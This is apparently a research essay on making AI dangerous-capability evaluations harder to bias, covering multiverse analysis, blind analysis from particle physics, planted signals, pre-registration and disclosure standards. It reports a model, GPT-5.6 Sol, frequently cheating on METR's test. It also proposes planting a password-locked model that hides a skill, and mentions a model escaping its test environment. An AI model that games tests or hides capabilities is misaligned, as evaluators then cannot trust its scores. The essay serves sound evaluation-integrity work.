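Weak options can also dilute an alarming result. If the evaluators added a third token budget, too small for the model to reach either baseline, they would have 12 more readings and the share that cross would fall from 42% to 28%, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

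The share of readings above a threshold is not the probability that the model is dangerous. It gives every combination equal weight, although nobody thinks they are all equally good, and it depends on how many versions of each option someone thought to include. The readings are also correlated, because they come from the same runs. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that multiverse analysis is based on the assumption that every method is correct. That assumption is wrong for token budgets when an attacker can afford the large one. The evaluators should then drop the small budget, which leaves eight of 12 readings above the threshold.

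To rule out danger, a developer therefore has to explain why each reading above the threshold is mistaken or irrelevant, even if most readings fall below it. Some may be high by chance, such as the 51% that is just above the 48% baseline, and more runs could check that.

Unlisted choices are harder to deal with. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of AI analysts, notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 of their agents' decisions using a fixed list, about a third did not fit. In one example, an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Independent teams, human or AI, could help evaluators find such choices before settling the list.

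The cost of testing a choice depends on whether it needs new runs. Evaluators can change the scoring rule, the treatment of cheating or the baseline by reanalysing saved results, provided they have already collected both human baselines. The invented example needs only 200 model runs, which would cost about $2,000 at the average of roughly $10 for AISI's long runs. Testing five scaffolds would raise the cost to $10,000, and also repeating every run five times would raise it to $50,000. A large developer could afford that, but an outside tester perhaps could not. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 on the agents for their immigration curve, but those agents reanalysed an existing survey. A multiverse of laboratory trials would be far too expensive.

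### Attempts on AI safety benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities that ends with a verdict on whether the model crosses a threshold. METR varied only one choice to produce its three estimates for Sol. Miao and colleagues suggest extending their method to AI evaluations but have not done so.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) comes close to measuring how much these choices change frontier model results, but it tested 13 open models instead. The researchers took the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful responses and scored the models' responses with each benchmark's method. On one benchmark's prompts, its own method rated 97% of the responses unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally changed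 results more than changing the prompts did, although the researchers call this finding suggestive because they tested so few models. One model's safety ranking varied across nine places.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the closest study of frontier models. Gringras tested whether scaffolds make six of them less safe, using 60,112 scored responses on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, but did not test dangerous capabilities. Gringras listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom and planned to run 1,000 to 2,000 combinations, but ran two smaller sets of 18 and 384 combinations.

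One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and has the model answer them separately, lowered the overall safety score by 7.3 percentage points, and the effect was significant in all 18 combinations of the smaller set. Results were less consistent for a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. The score fell by 0.8 points in the main analysis but improved significantly in 74.2% of the combinations in the larger set. The main analysis alone would not have shown that the direction of the effect was in doubt.

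The specification curve also did not reveal a serious error. In a side experiment, a scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which made one software framework appear 48 points better than another. Gringras found the fault by reading the model's raw answers, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Running more combinations would not have helped if they all used the same program.

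## Blind analysis in particle physics and its use in AI evaluation

A multiverse analysis reports how the result would have changed with each choice. Particle physicists often use blind analysis instead, which means they make their choices while the result is hidden from them. They still have several defensible options, but they cannot pick one because it gives the answer they want.

### Why physicists began hiding their results

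Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, date the modern practice to about 1990, but the concern about unconscious bias is older. In 1932, Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio that depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", and had asked a machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Dunnington measured the angle only after finishing the rest of the analysis.

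Klein and Roodman looked for signs that other physicists had done so. They took past measurements of four particle properties, such as the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each with the published average at the time and with the 2004 average. They used chi-squared, which divides each gap between a measurement and a reference value by the measurement's stated error, squares the results and adds them up. If the stated errors and the reference values are accurate, chi-squared should be close to the number of measurements, here a little over 80. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the 2004 ones, so the measurements were closer to the averages physicists accepted at the time than to the better, later ones.

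Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and accept that shared techniques could have produced it. Golub, who opposes blind analysis, points out in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) that the big shifts came with big improvements in accuracy, which suggests new methods rather than biased physicists. The plots cannot show which explanation is correct. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes another case of suspiciously close agreement, among measurements of B-meson lifetimes, that chance would produce only 1.5% of the time.

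The best-known case concerns quarks, which carry a third or two thirds of the electron's charge and have only ever been found bound inside larger particles. Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977) reported that William Fairbank's group had apparently found fractional charge on two levitated niobium balls. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) reports that by 1981, 14 of the group's 39 measurements showed such a charge. But the group had seen the resulting charges while deciding which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to each charge and subtract it only after the group had made all these decisions.

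Accounts of what happened next differ. Junk and Lyons write that the experiment published no further results. Oser's lecture *Blind Analyses* (2010) says that the group tried the procedure on new data and the fractional charges disappeared. A personal blog post, *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013), says that the group published blind results but warned that the apparatus had been badly set up. If the post is right, the faulty apparatus could also explain why the signal vanished, and the story is weaker evidence for blinding than physicists usually suggest.

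Oser's lecture also includes a simulation in which slight tuning creates a false signal. An imaginary student has about 2,500 events, with ten measured quantities for each. The student has theoretical reasons to discard events that score above roughly 0.9 on any quantity, but none for preferring 0.88 or 0.92. For each quantity, the student picks the cut-off in that narrow range that makes the signal look strongest. In 1,000 simulated datasets with no signal, this raised the chance of a result three standard errors above zero from 0.2% to 4.5%.

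### Ways to hide an answer

The hidden signal box suits searches for rare events. Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which the standard theory does not allow. Any such decay would have appeared within a known range of mass and momentum. The team hid the events in that range, tuned its selection rules on events outside it, and only then looked inside. It found no events there, so it published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs. The method works only if physicists know where the signal would be and can estimate, without looking inside the box, how many ordinary events will fall there.

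For a precise measurement, physicists can use a hidden offset. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter, and its software displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where the computer chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. Theorists expected a true value of up to about 15 ten-thousandths. C typically varied by about 60 ten-thousandths, so the number on the screen gave nothing away. The team could still see how far a correction moved the result, but the secret sign hid the direction. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to study its errors properly, but it kept the offset until a week before the announcement.

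Physicists can also tune an analysis on neighbouring or simulated data. Chekanov (2021) writes in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* that the teams that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 had reliable predictions for the signal and the background, and fixed their selection rules before looking at the signal region. Simulations miss faults that nobody has thought to simulate, so Junk and Lyons describe an intermediate step in which the team examines real events that fail one of the selection rules. These events sometimes reveal an unexpected source of background.

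When no good substitute for the real data exists, a team can tune its analysis on a small sample of that data. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO did this in a search for short bursts, using 10% of its data. The team had to exclude that 10% from the final result because rules tuned on a sample partly fit its chance features. Oser describes a heavy-ion experiment that seemed to have found a new particle. The team then divided a new dataset in this way, and the signal did not appear in the blind part.

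When the result is a simple count, physicists can hide it by changing the number of events in the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory added an unknown number of events from neutrons that cosmic rays had knocked loose, and removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. The analysts could study realistic data in detail without knowing whether the true total was higher or lower than the one they saw.

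### Opening the box

Physicists call revealing the result "unblinding". At the BABAR experiment in California, analysts present their work while the result is still hidden, and a review committee or a wider group has to be satisfied with the work before anyone sees the result. Oser's definition of a blind analysis also includes a commitment to publish whatever the result is. Otherwise a team could see a result it disliked and quietly start again.

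Teams may still correct mistakes after unblinding. Lyons (2015), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, says the unwritten rule is to change nothing "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". The example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurred at midnight on the first Saturday of the month. Oser asks teams that make a correction to publish the blind answer as well, explain what was wrong with it, and say that the corrected answer is not blind. Oser also advises teams to list every check they would make if the answer looked absurd, and to make those checks before unblinding.

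That advice addresses a weakness that Chekanov describes. After unblinding, physicists check a surprising result extensively, and those who lack confidence in their error estimates sometimes enlarge them until the result looks less surprising. They do neither for an expected result, so scrutiny becomes selective again as soon as the result is known.

### Planted signals

LIGO also tests whether its scientists would notice a real signal. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how actuators push the detector's test masses to imitate a passing gravitational wave, which tests everything from the hardware to the final analysis. LIGO normally marks these simulated signals in the data, but in a "blind injection challenge" a small team adds them in secret. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010)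 explains that the analysts do not know how many there are, or whether there are any.

In 2010 a strong candidate appeared, which the scientists nicknamed the Big Dog. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) recounts how they investigated it, wrote a polished article and voted to submit it if the envelope naming the planted signals was empty. The envelope showed that the Big Dog had been planted. Their analysis had estimated that noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years, so the detectors, the software and the collaboration's way of reaching a decision had all passed the test.

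In an earlier challenge, the planted signal fell in a period of ground vibration at one detector, and a data-quality rule excluded that period. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the main list of events therefore missed the signal. The scientists found it when they searched the excluded periods, but only after the organisers had revealed the answer. The rule was sensible, but without the planted signal they might not have learned that the rule could remove what they were looking for.

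Planted signals need good records. *GW070605* (2026) reports that an apparent merger of two neutron stars, found by reanalysing LIGO data from 2007, was a blind injection that nobody had documented.

### Blinding an AI evaluation

In a 2015 *Nature* article, the social psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter argued that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. They name two obstacles, both of which apply to AI developers. The technical obstacle is that the blinded data must keep the features analysts need. The motivational obstacle is that researchers have to accept a method that may make it harder to get the results they would like.

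Grading is the easiest part of blind analysis to transfer to AI evaluation. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists scored transcripts from two AI systems, labeled only with random codes. They did not know the hypothesis, which system had produced each transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs, and the researchers had removed formatting marks and length data. *K-Bench* (2026) blinded three AI judges in a similar way, deleting the names of models and companies from the answers and withholding the cost per token, because prices can identify a company.

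Analysts can also work blind. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the researchers specified the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which model was which. According to *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), an AI agent doing the analysis should be blinded to the same information as a human analyst would be. An agent that has read about a model in its training data could otherwise draw on the model's reputation.

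Shuffling model names gives little protection when one model is obviously stronger than the rest, but adding a hidden offset to the scores can help. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% and a model's true score is 48%, but excluding some runs with a broken tool would raise it to 51%. With a hidden offset of −13 points, the analysts see the score rise from 35% to 38% and cannot tell that the exclusion moves it across the threshold.

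But with only a secret shift, analysts can still see that the exclusion raises the score. Physicists mostly drift towards an expected value, so hiding the true result protects them. A developer that wants to release a model is happy with any low score, and an analyst with the same wish could choose the lower-scoring option every time without knowing where the threshold lies. The secret sign therefore matters more than the shift in safety evaluation. With a negative sign and a constant of 90, the same exclusion would lower the displayed score from 42 to 39, even though it raises the true score.

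Blinding cannot hide everything, because anyone can work out that excluding suspicious passes lowers a score. Evaluators can instead develop their exclusion rules on an older model's runs, as physicists tune on neighbouring data, and then apply them unchanged to the new model. This fails if the new model goes wrong in ways the older one did not, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's test. A small sample of the new model's runs would reveal such problems, and evaluators could then leave that sample out of the score. They should set aside whole tasks rather than individual runs, because runs at the same task resemble one another. Setting aside 40 of 400 tasks would raise the standard error of a score near 50% only from 2.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

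Evaluators could also plant a model of known ability among those they test. It might be an older model under a new name, or a model trained to do a harmless stand-in task well but hide that skill unless given a password. If the elicitation team fails to bring out the known skill, its failure to find dangerous skills in other models is weaker evidence that they lack them. Physicists run similar checks with signals they already understand. Junk and Lyons consider these checks particularly important when an analysis finds nothing, and evaluators report such a result when they rule out a dangerous skill.

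A few planted models would give only a rough estimate of the evaluators' detection rate. If the evaluators detect three out of three, their true detection rate could still be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence), because 0.37³ is about 0.05. If they detect ten out of ten, it could still be as low as 74%.

### A protocol for a biology evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can plan difficult virology work, and has 60 open-ended tasks that specialists can mark as pass or fail. A fully blind evaluation might run as follows.

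1. The evaluators write down the decision rule. Danger begins at a true pass rate of 60%, and they will claim a rule-out only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that. With 60 tasks, the model may pass at most 28.
2. They divide the work. An elicitation team prepares the model, a data manager keeps the key to the codes, specialists grade the answers, and analysts calculate the result. A safety monitor may look at anything but does not grade or analyse.
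3. The elicitation team improves the prompts and tools on 20 practice tasks and hands over a finished set-up. It does not see the 60 main tasks.
4. The analysts write rules for crashes, refusals and cheating. They use an older model's practice runs and a few from the new model, none of which count towards the result.
5. The data manager collects answers to the main tasks from five sources: the new model, two older models, human specialists and a planted model. The planted model is an older one that has specialists' notes for most of the tasks, so it should do well.
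6. The data manager removes names, standardises the layout, gives each of the 300 answers a random code and slips in 30 duplicates.
7. Two specialists grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. They also guess which source wrote it. The duplicates show whether graders are consistent.
8. Reviewers apply the exclusion rules to the runs from all the AI models, checking passes as carefully as failures, and log every decision.
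9. The analysts finish their code on sources labelled A to E, with a secret sign and shift for each. They make every check they would make if the result looked absurd, and draft a conclusion for each possible verdict.
10. People outside the team approve the unblinding, and the developer commits to publishing the result.
11. The data manager identifies the planted model first. If the decision rule would have cleared it, the evaluation cannot support a rule-out, and the team investigates before going further.
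12. The data manager reveals the other sources, the analysts run the finished code, and the developer publishes the verdict.

Suppose the new model passes 26 tasks, low enough for a rule-out. A week later, someone discovers that the software cut off several long answers, and three of them pass when specialists grade them in full. This raises the score to 29, too high for a rule-out. The developer should publish both scores and withdraw the claim. Step 9 is meant to catch such a fault earlier, before anyone knows how it would affect the verdict.

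At 20 minutes per answer, the two rounds of grading would take 220 hours. Grading only the answers from the new model and the human specialists, without duplicates, would take 80 hours. The extra 140 hours come to about two working days for each of ten graders, and part of that time goes to comparisons with older models that the developer might want anyway.

### Where the analogy strains

Physicists usually let software select their events, while evaluators have to read transcripts to find cheating, refusals and broken tools. Klein and Roodman concede that there may be no workable blind technique when people accept or reject events one at a time. This is a serious limit for evaluators, because a reader of transcripts will often see whether a run succeeded. But the reader need not know which model produced the run, how many other runs succeeded or how close the total is to the threshold. Mixing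 runs from several models and giving each reader a random share would hide most of this information.

Elicitation is harder to blind, because the team has to see whether its changes work. Separating it from the analysis at least stops the people who improve the set-up from also deciding which runs count. Large physics collaborations make a similar division. Dedicated groups calibrate the detector for everyone, so that nobody can adjust the calibration to suit one result. The data manager could also add the same hidden number to every practice score. The team would see that a new prompt had added 6 points, but not whether the model was now close enough to the threshold to make stopping convenient. Anyone who read enough transcripts could still estimate the real score, so a fixed budget of time and tokens is also necessary.

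Chekanov argues that strict blinding is unsuitable for many searches at the Large Hadron Collider, because theorists cannot predict the background as precisely as the detectors measure it. For these searches, Chekanov would let physicists look directly at the data as long as they use standard selection rules from groups not involved in the search. AI evaluators, who seldom know in advance what a dangerous result will look like, could likewise look directly at their data if they used exclusion rules from an outside body.

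A model's writing style can identify it even when its name is hidden. *K-Bench* acknowledges this, and the clinical comparison treated answers with citations as secondary evidence partly because a system's choice of sources might identify it. The graders' guesses in step 7 measure how well they can identify the models. If they choose between two models and are right in 120 of 200 cases (60%), they are nearly three standard errors above chance, and the blinding is incomplete. Style may not be the cause, however. *Everything but the Software* (2026) warns that patterns in performance can suggest which model is which, and reformatting cannot hide that one answer is better than another.

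Some dangers are too urgent to wait for unblinding. If a model breaks out of its test environment or finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, someone has to act that day. The safety monitor can act, breaking the blind if necessary, as long as the developer records when and why. Waiting to look can also delay less urgent findings, as in a story that Klein and Roodman repeat from the physicist Burt Richter. His team was looking for a rare decay and concentrated on reducing background, because an earlier experiment had set a very low limit on the signal. After another laboratory saw the decay at about 100 times that limit, Richter's team looked and found a signal it "could have seen on the first day". Klein and Roodman reply that a team which explores part of its data openly would not miss something so large. In AI evaluation, the practice tasks and the safety monitor serve that purpose.

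A small evaluator may have one team do everything. Chekanov reports that this is also the most common arrangement at the Large Hadron Collider, and that small teams with easy access to the data may look at the hidden region, intentionally or not. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a proposal for blinding in psychology, says that the method needs at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to analyse them. The choice of the first party matters because whoever prepares the blinded answers is not blind. It can be a colleague from another project or an outside organisation. For example, a group at the University of California, Irvine, that was testing the law of gravity left the exact mass of one of its weights with someone outside the collaboration.

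Golub makes the more basic objection that blinding makes it harder to find errors and that physicists have adopted it to solve a problem that may not exist. Golub thinks blinding belongs in medicine, where the problem is real, though even there drug companies' interests made it necessary to register trials in advance as well. In physics, Golub would rather rely on the character of physicists. But a developer testing its own product is in much the same position as a drug company, so Golub's reasoning supports blinding in AI evaluation.

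### Does blinding change results, and who does it?

The best numbers on the effect of blinding come from biology. Researchers in Australia compared 83 pairs of evolutionary biology papers on similar topics, with data collected blind in only one paper of each pair. Effects were 27% stronger on average in the non-blind papers, according to LabOnline's *Call for more blind data recording* (2015). Blinding was not randomly assigned, so some of the gap may come from blind studies being more careful in other ways. The figure also concerns data recording, which is closer to grading a model's answers than to choosing which data to exclude. In a survey of ecology, evolution and behaviour research described in Nautilus' *The Best Way to Reduce Research Bias Is Hiding in Plain View*, only about 13% of the experiments open to observer bias reported using blinding.

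In physics, the evidence for blind analysis consists mostly of individual cases. In the 1980s, several experiments reported high-energy gamma rays from an object called Cygnus X-3, at modest statistical significance and after a lot of work on the data. Later experiments that used blind analysis detected none, but their detectors were also far more sensitive, so blinding cannot explain all of the difference. MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves want researchers to treat the value of each method as an open question and test it.

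AI evaluators could run such a test cheaply. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a design in which language models score answers twice, first with the name of the model that wrote them hidden and then with it shown. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the name. The 4,806 assessments by AI judges in *K-Bench* cost about $1,000, or 21 cents each, so a developer could repeat the comparison for every release.

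Parts of the method are already in use. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) withheld the key to its anonymous codes from its reviewers. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) registered three blind comparisons of AI-generated materials, covering 1,885 pairs, and nobody examined a result until all the votes were in. It also checked the rater for drift and for a preference for one side of the screen. The Hong trial of laboratory novices kept its analysts blind while the researchers changed one target. None of these studies used every step of the protocol above, and all but the Hong trial are studies of usefulness. For chemical and biological evaluations with human graders, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether the grading was blind, which lets readers check one step of the protocol.

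The word "blind" can be misleading in AI evaluation. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts, using software that kept the test confidential. This prevents a developer from training on the questions, but it does not hide the scores from the people who decide which runs to exclude.

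## Fixing the analysis in advance and disclosing it

Blind analysts make their choices after the results exist but before seeing them. Pre-registration moves these choices earlier. Evaluators record a dated analysis plan before anyone knows the results, usually in a registry that keeps the original version. Readers can then check the published analysis against the plan.

### What a plan would contain

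The table sketches a plan for testing whether a model can attack computer networks. All the numbers are invented.

| Choice | What the evaluators commit to |
|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Six weeks of work on prompts and scaffolds, using 40 practice tasks |
| Stopping rule | Raise the token budget until doubling it adds less than 1 point on the practice tasks, or until it reaches 200 million tokens |
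| Exclusions | Resume crashed runs from a saved point, and drop a task only if two reviewers who haven't seen the scores agree that it is broken |
| Scoring | Count a run as a success if a program confirms that the model reached its target, even by exploiting the test environment |
| Summary measure | The share of 400 main tasks that the model completes at least once in five runs |
| Baseline | Specialists with a day for each task, who complete 60% |
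| Decision rule | Claim a rule-out only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 60%, and otherwise treat the model as above the threshold |
| Deviations | Log each change with its date, the reason, who had seen which scores, and the result with and without it |

The deviation log has to record who had seen which scores when each change was made, because a change that would have been harmless before the results arrived may be suspect afterwards. Anthropic keeps part of such a record for its safety policy by publishing each version with a marked-up comparison. Three versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. Readers can see that version 3.3, which reworded the higher biological threshold, took effect on 26 May, but they can't see whether anyone had seen Mythos 5's results by then.

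### Two templates

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies of how AI agents behave. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the token and retry limits, and how they will treat refusals. If a language model grades the answers, they record its version and prompt too.

They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. A researcher who tried 15 prompts and registered one may have chosen it because it gave the expected result, and the registration alone would not reveal this. To show how much room there is to choose a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

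The template allows plans with several stages, as long as researchers write the rules for moving between them beforehand. For example, they might add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. This suits elicitation well because evaluators who don't know which scaffold a new model will need can still decide in advance what to try if the first one fails.

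*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers a whole evaluation project. Version 1.0 divides the project into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before they run pilots, and explain every deviation in the final report.

In the analysis phase, however, evaluators explore the data and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. This is sensible if they find a corrupted file, but it also lets them choose an analysis based on what they see in the data, which registration is meant to prevent. The protection then depends on evaluators recording their changes honestly.

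*PREP-Eval* mainly addresses developers who make their systems look good, for instance by reporting only favorable benchmarks. Its worked examples include a customer-service agent and a choice between two face-recognition systems, but no test of a frontier model against a danger threshold. In such a test, a low score suits the developer, so the plan needs firmer rules about minimum effort than *PREP-Eval* provides.

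Some economists doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a convenient result. That seems right, but low cost also makes it easy to register a study after running it. The template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, which makes cheating riskier but doesn't prevent it.

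### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers who use a language model to label data finish their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model to appear. Researchers cannot secretly test their method on that model before registering because it does not exist yet.

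They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews were AI-written, although the reviews were from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as manipulating the result if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

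Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had manipulated the result on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 manipulations in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed on the next model.

These rates look less impressive beside how often any configuration reached the bar.

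| Task | All valid results that reached the bar | Manipulations that reached it again on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, so most of these "manipulations" were probably luck. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the threshold for statistical significance on 100 pairs. The study is good evidence that testing on a new model reveals lucky results, but weaker evidence that a prompt that really does push models towards one answer would stop working on a new model.

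A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next model. When Thomas and colleagues considered only one company's models at a time, at least half of the manipulations still failed, though the numbers were small. This result is more relevant to a developer, whose next model may closely resemble its last.

Safety evaluators could adopt this method easily, since they already test each new model as it arrives. They would have to register before the developer has an early version of the model to try, and they could choose the language model that grades the answers in the same way. But two parts of the method need changing:

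- The registered set-up should be a minimum. Newer models can often make use of more tokens, so evaluators should be free to try harder but not less hard.
- Thomas and colleagues discard a model if more than half of its outputs are invalid. In a test of dangerous skills, a refusal could count as invalid, and the model would then escape the test. Evaluators should switch to a version that doesn't refuse.

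### How plans fare in other sciences

Vaccaro cites research finding that registered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This suggests that registration is working in psychology, but more null results would be less reassuring in safety evaluation, where a null result is often the convenient one.

Researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined the 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* had marked as preregistered between 2015 and 2017. Twenty-five deviated from their plans, and only one of these disclosed all of its deviations. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes, and each added about five outcomes without saying that they were new.

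Vague plans are also common. Bakker and colleagues (2020) found that registrations on a detailed form left researchers less freedom than those in a looser format, but neither format eliminated it. A plan as vague as "We will exclude invalid runs" would still let evaluators choose any of the ways of handling cheating that METR tried on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures show that registration achieves little unless someone compares the report with the plan. For an AI evaluation, an outside evaluator who receives both before the developer publishes its verdict could make that comparison. The figures don't show how many conclusions were wrong, because some departures from the plan are improvements.

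### A fixed rule can favour release

The main objection to registration is that it fixes the choices but doesn't ensure they are good. Any of the 24 readings in the invented hacking evaluation could have been registered as a complete and precise plan, and 14 of them would have placed the model below the threshold. A developer that had tried the options on an older model could probably guess which ones, then register one of them and follow it perfectly.

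This can happen without any such intention. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating before it tested Sol, and that rule gave the lowest of its three estimates. If METR had followed the rule and published only that estimate, it would have appeared to have done nothing wrong.

Sol also shows that new behaviour can make an analysis plan obsolete. Counting cheating runs as failures makes little difference to the estimate when a model rarely cheats, but Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on this rule. Registering the plan more formally would not have prevented this problem.

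Evaluators can state a cautious default for ambiguous results. Suppose they clear a model when they judge its pass rate to be below 60%, and the evaluation has 100 tasks. If they assume the rate is below 60% unless the results show it is above, they will clear a model with a true rate of exactly 60% about 98% of the time. If they instead use the cautious default and assume the rate is above 60% unless the results rule that out, they will clear that model about 3% of the time.

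The cautious default also flags some safer models. With 100 tasks, a model with a true rate of 50% would fail to get a rule-out about 46% of the time. With 400 tasks, this falls to about 2%. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development over unjustified assumptions is a stricter default of the same kind.

A developer that writes its own plan can cancel out a cautious default by setting a high threshold or assuming a weak attacker. Someone outside the company should therefore review the plan before registration, when neither side knows how a choice will affect the verdict.

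Evaluators can also report the planned and unplanned analyses side by side. Vaccaro accepts deviations if researchers disclose and justify them, and suggests they can register a whole multiverse analysis, including the rule for combining its results. METR did much of this for Sol by reporting three estimates. With a cautious default, the gap between 11 hours and more than 270 would have ruled out claiming from the tests alone that Sol was below a threshold within that range.

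Evaluators who publish both the planned and the revised analysis still need a rule for which one decides the verdict. Their plan could require stronger grounds for changes that favour release. An unplanned correction that raises a dangerous-capability score would take effect immediately, while one that lowers it would need approval from reviewers who had not seen the total score. For example, if evaluators found that a model passed six tasks because the answers had leaked, they would publish the score without those tasks but base the verdict on the original score until the reviewers approved the change.

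This rule is biased on purpose, and it will sometimes delay a harmless model because of a faulty test. The delay can be short, since reviewers can check six tasks in a day. But the rule makes upward corrections easier to accept than downward ones, so the adjusted scores are too high, and evaluators should not use them to estimate what a model can do or to compare models.

### Disclosing the choices

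Developers who don't register a plan can still disclose what they did. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers state which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, whether they registered those conditions, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results. They can withhold details that might help an attacker, provided an independent body sees those details and adds a statement to the report.

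*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared this standard with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met any of the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have shown the conclusion to be wrong. The companies broke no promise, since they had published the reports before the standard existed, but readers need those two items to judge a rule-out.

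Disclosure can matter even for a routine choice of format. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct option each, and it scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which a model must identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had named its format, but readers could not have known that the format might obscure an improvement. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest.

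*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to the quality of the report, not of the evaluation or the conclusion. A reporting standard like this limits a developer's freedom to leave out methods and baselines, but not its freedom to choose the method. A developer can therefore meet every criterion after picking the most convenient analysis.

Developers have also begun to publish advice on evaluation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It warns that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests someone built. This helps readers decide how far to trust an audit of a model's behaviour, but the guidance does not cover tests of specific capabilities, which capability thresholds depend on. It is also voluntary, so it can improve evaluators' choices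 but cannot stop them from changing those choices later.

OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim an evaluation was designed to test. If evaluators record the claim beforehand, they cannot easily present a test of coding skill as evidence about cyberattacks, but they can still choose how much evidence the claim needs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check choices that never reach a published report, but only if they have enough access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer and deeper access would reduce false negatives and false positives, and that lasting access to the same model would keep developers from showing only their best runs.

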